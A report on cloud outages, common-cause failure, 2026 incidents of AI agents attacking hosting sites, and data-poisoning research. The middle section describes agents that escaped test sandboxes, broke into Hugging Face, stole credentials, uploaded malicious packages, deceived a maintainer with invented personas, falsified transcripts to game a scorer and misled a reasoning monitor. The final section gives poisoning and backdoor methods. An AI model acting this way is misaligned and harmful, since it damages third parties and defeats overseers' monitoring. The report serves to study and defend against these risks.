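A back-up can even cause an outage. Workday, which supplies personnel and finance software, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies the day after Microsoft's began. Kerravala attributes the Workday outage to an unintended connection between the company's live databases and its disaster-recovery system, the copy it keeps for emergencies.

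### Routes, drones and chatbots

Some large customers of the content delivery network Cloudflare bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for those blocks. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of these announcements, a quarter of the total, and the services behind them became unreachable. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces this to a new clean-up program. The program should have requested a list of the blocks due for deletion, but its request left one value empty, so the server returned a list of all the blocks. The program then started deleting them one by one.

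Three-quarters of the blocks were unaffected because the program worked through the list gradually and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Many customers could restore their own announcements through Cloudflare's website, but for about 300 blocks the program had also deleted settings, which Cloudflare had to rebuild. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline shows about five hours between the first withdrawals and the last repair.

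The clean-up program belonged to a campaign called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which aimed to make changes safer by replacing manual steps with automated ones. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the incident, as AWS's spare Enactors had. Customers' own redundancy made no difference. Laravel (2026) reports that its web hosting service, Laravel Cloud, was unreachable for about three and a quarter hours while its applications and databases were working normally.

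In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. Cloud companies spread a region over several sites because a fire or a power cut rarely affects more than one, but a military attacker can target several sites, even in more than one country. A copy in Europe would have protected a Gulf newspaper against the drones, but not against a faulty update that AWS installed everywhere.

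Even a single site can lose both its main power supply and its protection. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to one of Google's three data centre zones in London. Google's report also blamed a misconfigured controller. The failure disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours.

Haranas also counts several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August 2026, and one of Google's Gemini, among the year's ten biggest. A second assistant may not help during an outage if it rents the same cloud. It might also struggle with the extra demand, as Microsoft's remaining servers did. If ChatGPT failed and all its visitors turned to the other six assistants in the October 2026 visit figures, those six would receive about 2.3 times their usual traffic. Nobody has yet seen a shift of that size, and many users would probably wait for ChatGPT to return.

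### Common-cause failure in numbers

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect disables several supposedly independent components together. After an outage of Microsoft's content delivery service on 29 October 2025, the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes noted that corrupted instructions from one source can affect servers in ten countries at once.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose a publisher keeps three copies of its archive, and each copy has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three on the same day is

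0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that hits all three, such as a faulty update. Each copy is still unavailable about 1% of the time, but this now consists of a 0.1% chance of a shared failure and a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own. The chance of losing all three becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Each copy is as reliable as before, but losing the whole archive is a thousand times as likely.

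| Event | Independent copies | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two copies fail | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| All three copies fail | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| All four copies fail | 0.000001% | 0.100% |
| At least two of three copies are wrong | 0.030% | 0.124% |

Adding copies is nearly useless once most of the risk of losing them all comes from a shared cause. A fourth copy makes total loss a hundred times less likely if copies fail independently, but the chance stays at 0.1% if a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Reducing that share to a hundredth would lower the chance to about 0.01%. A law that only required more copies would therefore achieve little, as would consulting several AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

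The last row of the table concerns integrity. One working copy is enough to end an outage, but a reader who has two conflicting copies cannot tell which is right. At least two of the three must be correct for a majority vote to work. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With a tenth of the errors shared, it is

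0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%.

That is only about a fourfold rise, but the errors also become much harder to notice. When errors are independent, a wrong majority nearly always leaves one correct copy to contradict it. The two wrong copies are also unlikely to contain the same false figure, so the calculation overstates the danger in this case. When errors are shared, about 80% of wrong majorities are unanimous, and comparing the three copies would then reveal no disagreement.

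The 1% and the tenth are invented, and a company would need a long record of failures to estimate its real figures. The calculation also assumes that the shared cause arises by chance. Geer and colleagues warned of deliberate attacks on a shared flaw, and in such an attack the shared portion may be close to 100%.

### Outages as evidence about tampering

All these outages were accidents or physical attacks, and people noticed them quickly. Cloudflare's engineers were responding 17 minutes after the first withdrawals. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread failures began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). By contrast, the attackers who hijacked Notepad++ updates kept going for about six months. Outages show how many people depend on a component, but they are poor evidence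 of how easily someone could secretly alter what passes through it.

The effects of an outage and of tampering can differ a lot, even at the same component. Emptying DynamoDB's address record cut programs off from the database. If an attacker had instead replaced the addresses with those of another machine, programs using encrypted connections would normally have refused to connect unless that machine had a valid certificate for DynamoDB's name, so a crude attempt at tampering would probably have looked like another outage. Someone who could edit articles in a newspaper's own database would not face this obstacle, because the newspaper's site would deliver the altered text over a properly encrypted connection.

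The outages show how much damage one process can do with permissions it legitimately has. AWS's Enactors and Cloudflare's clean-up program had permission to change addresses because that was their job. An attacker who stole those permissions could delete as much, and so could an AI agent that had them and pursued its task recklessly. But deletions are easy to notice, and someone who wants to deceive readers has to keep the service working.

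One part of the AWS outage came closer to an integrity failure. The customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but still locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed it to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system failed to respond. The system did respond, but with invalid data, so the bypass never started. Many back-ups likewise take over only when the main system stops responding, so they offer no protection when it keeps running but returns wrong data.

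At Microsoft, the outage weakened defences against malicious content. One feature was late in removing dangerous emails that had already been delivered, because it could not get updated threat information. Some users who clicked a link may have seen an option to skip the safety check, depending on their organisation's settings. Slashdot mentions no attack that exploited this, but an attacker could time a fraudulent message for an outage, or cause an outage in order to send one.

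Comparing how often outages and tampering appear in the public record would be misleading, because an outage at a large provider becomes news within the hour, while a successful alteration is recorded only if somebody finds it. Haranas attributes the major outages of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks, but a list of outages would leave out an attack that didn't interrupt service.

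Repairs made after outages also tend to guard against fast or large failures. Cloudflare plans to halt changes automatically when they happen too fast or affect too many customers, and AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such limits would help against a runaway program, including a runaway AI agent, but someone who altered a few articles a day would stay far below them.

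## Have AI systems already attacked the places that host code, models and data?

Yes, in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and flooded the package registry RubyGems, and an Anthropic model put a malicious package on PyPI. An agent is an AI model that runs programs and takes a series of actions by itself. The developers had given these systems tests or training tasks, but nobody had told the systems to attack those sites. By this report's definitions, these were cases of misalignment.

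### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Besides models and datasets, Hugging Face hosts Spaces, which are small web applications that people often use to demonstrate a model. Researchers and companies load files from the site straight into their programs, so a sabotaged file could end up in many products.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure that runs its live service. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the company's services use. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

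Five days later OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a deeper intrusion than the first disclosure had suggested. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for cloud accounts, code storage and the company's internal messaging. They went from a single machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

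Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean". A company can compare its own software with a known good copy, but it has no such reference for millions of files that users change.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. Its staff then used AI agents, running on an open-weight model, to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The intruder had spread through the system over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that in July the alert did not reach them that quickly.

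OpenAI was slower, although it had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity from an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. It took the system offline, repaired it and resumed testing two days later. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began.

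### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The best figures for the number of agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Hugging Face's figure of "tens of thousands" is a count of actions, not agents, so it does not conflict with the figure of 700.

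Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives cheating as a main cause, with agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive, which was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answer they were supposed to submit, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

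The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. The agents' harmless aim and apparent grasp of the rules therefore did little to protect Hugging Face.

### Thousands of packages on RubyGems

RubyGems is the public package registry for the programming language Ruby. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts for about four days because bots were uploading junk packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported more than 500 of these packages and suggested that the target was RubyGems itself, because there was little evidence of an attack on its users.

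Socket, a software security company, found that one group of packages held council calendars, agendas and other meeting pages from the public websites of the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket suggested that the uploads might be spam, an experimental worm, a deliberate test of the registry, or an automated program using RubyGems to store pages it had copied.

In September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx traced the packages to OpenAI's agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes their evidence. The first package appeared on 5 May, more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, and the agents uploaded another 88 in late May and June. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. The June agents also fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had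 posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki they used as a noticeboard, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed that the RubyGems agents were its own. The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the agents had used the site to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This fits the council pages and is probably a fair account of what the agents were trying to do.

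The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the agents also tried to steal API keys, the codes that let a program act on behalf of an account. They used a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, and one agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". It is unclear whether they obtained any keys. An intruder with the key of a popular package's maintainer could publish a new version in that maintainer's name.

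Willison complained mainly that OpenAI, according to the researchers, had never told RubyGems who was responsible for the attack. Either OpenAI had not found the attack in its own records, or it had found it and kept quiet. OpenAI's August report had called the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, a claim that the RubyGems findings made hard to defend sixteen days later.

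### Nineteen actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. To see the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and given the agents internet access, so they took these actions without breaking out of anything.

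Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a dependable rate, because one agent took most of the actions in a single long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the agent think it could only succeed by going beyond the exercise.

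In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept the change, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. In a similar attack, discovered in 2024, a human planted the xz backdoor by winning a maintainer's trust.

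AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour and found no harm to the outside world. However, AISI judged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

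### Claude's package on PyPI

Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. The package was available for about an hour, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*.

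Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view of Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

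Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the 30% may overstate how often they would take such actions on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had made the same claim when it was false. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because it also accepted that reasoning.

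### How one altered package reaches many computers

A modern program consists largely of other people's packages, which depend on further packages, so someone who installs one may receive dozens written by strangers. To get fixes quickly, many projects automatically accept new versions within a range, such as any later release whose number begins with 1. The computers that build a company's software often download these packages again each time they run, without anyone monitoring the process. An attacker who can publish one bad version of a popular package can therefore reach many of its users without deceiving each one individually.

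On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a programming library that many developers use, and released a malicious version, 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process that helped prepare OpenAI's Mac apps for release downloaded and ran that version. The process had access to a certificate that shows an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have tried to pass off a fake app as genuine.

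In May, a human-run attack on TanStack, another set of packages for web developers, exposed OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no malicious software signed with its certificates. It still had to re-sign all its apps, and Mac users had to update by 12 June to keep theirs working. In both attacks, one small component put at risk the signing keys that all users of OpenAI's apps relied on to know the apps were genuine.

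A simple calculation shows why the popularity of a package matters so much. The number of installations before anyone removes a bad version is roughly

installations per hour × share that accept the newest version × hours online.

Suppose people and machines install a package 240,000 times a day, or 10,000 times an hour, and half of these installations take the newest version. A bad version that stays up for one hour reaches 10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000 computers. If 1% of those hold the credentials to publish another package, the attacker can take over up to 50 more packages and repeat the process from each. These figures are invented to illustrate how an attack can spread beyond the first package even if the registry removes the bad version quickly.

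Mythos 5's package was online for about as long and reached 15 systems. It was new and nobody depended on it. Security companies routinely install new packages to examine them, which may be why it was installed at all. The Axios and TanStack attackers took over packages that already had many users. The AI agents' uploads have so far been in a weaker position to do damage, but the agents did seek better ones by trying to get keys on RubyGems and, in AISI's test, trying to get code into an existing project.

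Users can protect themselves by waiting a day or two before accepting a new version, which would have been long enough to avoid a malicious package that lasted an hour. But waiting also delays urgent repairs, and it works only if somebody else installs or inspects the new version in the meantime. Public registries normally give everyone the same file, so a single alert user can warn all the others. The attackers who redirected Notepad++ updates, by contrast, chose their victims individually, which helps explain why the attack lasted for months.

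Models and datasets can spread in the same way. Programs often download a model by name and get whichever version currently has that name, unless the programmer has specified an exact one. Checking a model is harder than checking a package, because a model consists of billions of numbers, not code a reviewer can read. Companies' own copies would also remain if the original site deleted its copy.

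### A dependency that everyone shares

Nearly all these deliveries depend on cryptography. A computer checks a digital signature before it installs an update, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. One company has to replace a stolen signing key, but a flaw in the mathematical method behind the signatures would be a common-cause failure, because it would affect every company that used the method and any back-ups that relied on it.

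If someone had replaced the addresses of Amazon's DynamoDB database with those of another machine, encrypted connections would normally have failed because that machine had no valid certificate. An attacker who could forge certificates would get past that check and could tamper with data without any visible sign. Switching to another cloud company would not help if the new one accepted the same kind of signature.

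This possibility has become less remote. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot check this claim while the findings stay private, but publishing them too early could help attackers. Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery, and other developers' models are also improving.

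Replacing a weak cryptographic method everywhere would take far longer than replacing a key. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI had to issue new certificates and get its Mac users to update, and that involved only one company's apps. None of the AI incidents described here required breaking cryptography. The agents used exposed or stolen credentials, software flaws and, in AISI's test, attempts at persuasion.

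### From theft to alteration

The agents in these incidents were trying to finish tests or look things up, and none is known to have set out to corrupt public information. Several also ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about what an ordinary customer's chatbot will do. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the software set-up and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

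They are better evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Criminals have no reason to keep a model's safeguards on, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A person could also give agents the aim that these ones lacked. Developers can't rely on removing impossible tasks either, because people at work often ask for things that turn out to be impossible.

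Access that lets an attacker steal files may also let them alter files, depending on the kind of access. Permission to read a private dataset does not include permission to change it, and the agents at first had read-only access to one group of Hugging Face's servers. But early in the attack they also found 14 users' credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. These gave write permission, so an agent could have replaced files in those users' accounts. It is not known whether any of the accounts held a widely used model.

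The agents did in fact change a number of things, as the table shows.

| What agents changed | What came of it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A private code repository at Hugging Face | They proposed a change, but it never reached the live service | OpenAI |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | They used them to store copied private data and to pass on commands | OpenAI |
| A trusted software image in an internal OpenAI store | An agent put its own version under the trusted name; OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it | OpenAI |
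| Records at a real company | Claude Opus 4.7 deleted some of them, having taken the company for its fictional target | Anthropic |
| Transcripts of the agents' own actions | About 7% of those examined contained small falsifications | Wijk and colleagues |

The agent's replacement of a software image, a ready-made package of programs that a computer can start directly, comes closest to the danger that concerns readers. The agent made the substitution so that its own test machine would run the replacement and it could pass the test. If it had done the same in a public registry, everyone who requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version. The agent showed that it could alter a trusted source, although it did so inside one company and for a narrow purpose.

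Both first-hand accounts of the falsified transcripts found that the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people. The accounts disagree about how well it worked. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

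Quietly falsifying public information would still be harder than anything on this list. The attacker would have to reach a source that many people use, choose a change that has the desired effect, and keep the source's owner from noticing. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to its public files, so an owner who checked would see a change they had not made. But a change made with the owner's credentials looks like an ordinary update to everyone else, and many owners rarely check old projects.

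It would also be harder to investigate. After the July intrusion, OpenAI could read what its agents had done and much of their reasoning, a record that a human intruder would not leave the victim. Even with such records, companies have been slow to find their own agents' attacks. Four months passed before outside researchers publicly connected OpenAI with the RubyGems uploads. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The company found it in August and then searched 481 million transcripts for others as serious.

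## How little poisoned data can corrupt a model?

An attacker can influence what AI models learn without breaking into Hugging Face, because developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Attempts to plant more dangerous behaviour or false beliefs have needed much more text, or produced effects that later training mostly removed.

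### From web page to training set

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl's copies of web pages. Developers use software to extract the text of each page and drop menus and other clutter. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps only pages in a chosen language, such as English, and a quality filter scores what remains. Developers also remove duplicates and mix the web text with other sources such as Wikipedia.

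Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's text would get through all this. They chose reader comments, because many sites let anyone post them, and found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In the saved copies, they replaced real comments with their own text. They posted nothing on live sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages carrying them, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed is therefore

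0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public training set whose filters they used. An attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it to reach the larger figure. Advertisements did not get through at all, because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public training sets, so one false page in its archive can reach all three. Their different filters give some protection, since a page that passes one may fail another, but Dolma 3 and DCLM extract text with the same program. An intruder who altered the archive would be harder to detect than one who altered a website, because the original page would be unchanged and the website's owner would see nothing wrong.

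### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an outsider could get material into such collections. They first examined ten image datasets whose makers publish lists of web addresses and captions, partly because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Everyone who uses a list has to download the images themselves. By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the listed addresses.

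Someone who spent $60 on expired web addresses could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Far fewer can be enough to corrupt a model. Researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misidentified the picture they had targeted. They also bought some expired addresses and counted visitors, without supplying any altered images. More than 800 downloads over six months could have included altered images.

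Their second attack targeted Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps any vandalism present when an article is copied. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit one just before its copy was made. From past edit records, the researchers estimated that someone could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They considered such high rates unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia can limit rapid editing and block abusive users.

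For image lists, the researchers proposed that the dataset's maker publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file. Altering the file changes its hash, so users can discard any image that does not match. This stops the attack but also removes many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched exactly, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

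Six of the datasets have since added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, a program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to their addresses, so this one change could protect most users. However, three newer datasets were released without hashes. Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. A hash or a delay would do little about a false page that nobody recognises as false. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare its pages with and no editors to correct them.

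Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-address attack and found none. Some people now openly try to poison models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a search summary that falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary is weak evidence of a corrupted model, because an AI search tool can pick up a false page when it answers.

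### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

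The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. That meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and did every run three times, which produced 72 models.

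A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gives to token *i*. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

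The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 500, models of all sizes learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, although the largest had by then trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. A model with *P* parameters trains on 20*P* tokens, and the poisoned share is

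420,000 / 20*P* = 21,000 / *P*.

The share therefore halves each time the model doubles in size. The table's last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to match the smallest model's.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
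| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

At the 0.1% used in earlier work, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length.

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, which may explain why adding more of it did so little to prevent the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

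Later fine-tuning experiments had similar results. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned examples produced a success rate of 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model's figure comes from a single run. Clean data can also help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. With 30,000 training examples, the backdoor worked best when 30% were poisoned, producing German 58.7% of the time, and did not work when all of them were. A developer who tested suspicious examples without the clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

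Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem is getting documents into the training set, not the number needed, because someone who could guarantee a place for one page could simply make it longer. At the comment experiment's success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into a training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but nobody has shown that 250 comments would be enough. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so each had only about a thirtieth as much text as a document in the 250-document study.

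### Do backdoors survive later training?

The 250-document result has important limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues also tested only pretrained models. Before release, developers normally add post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, but they did find that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

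There was already some evidence that backdoors could survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after it when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Their gibberish attack persisted at 0.001%, but that is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The most thorough follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger for the backdoor was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other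 was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the backdoor survived post-training on clean data. When requests contained the file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of them. In a single try, the rate was about 51%. When the trigger was the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, although results varied widely across repeated runs of the middle model. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones and hardly ever ran the command without the trigger.

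That attack used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish study. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so it takes roughly 2,000 of them to match the text in the 250 gibberish documents. But even with 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 tries for only 1.4% of requests, and 0.07% of the time in a single try.

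It is still unclear whether this kind of backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. In single runs with the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The difference could be due to dilution or chance. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but that study left the question open. Their own experiment is much better evidence of survival, and it shows that training a model to take a harmful action can require far more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish.

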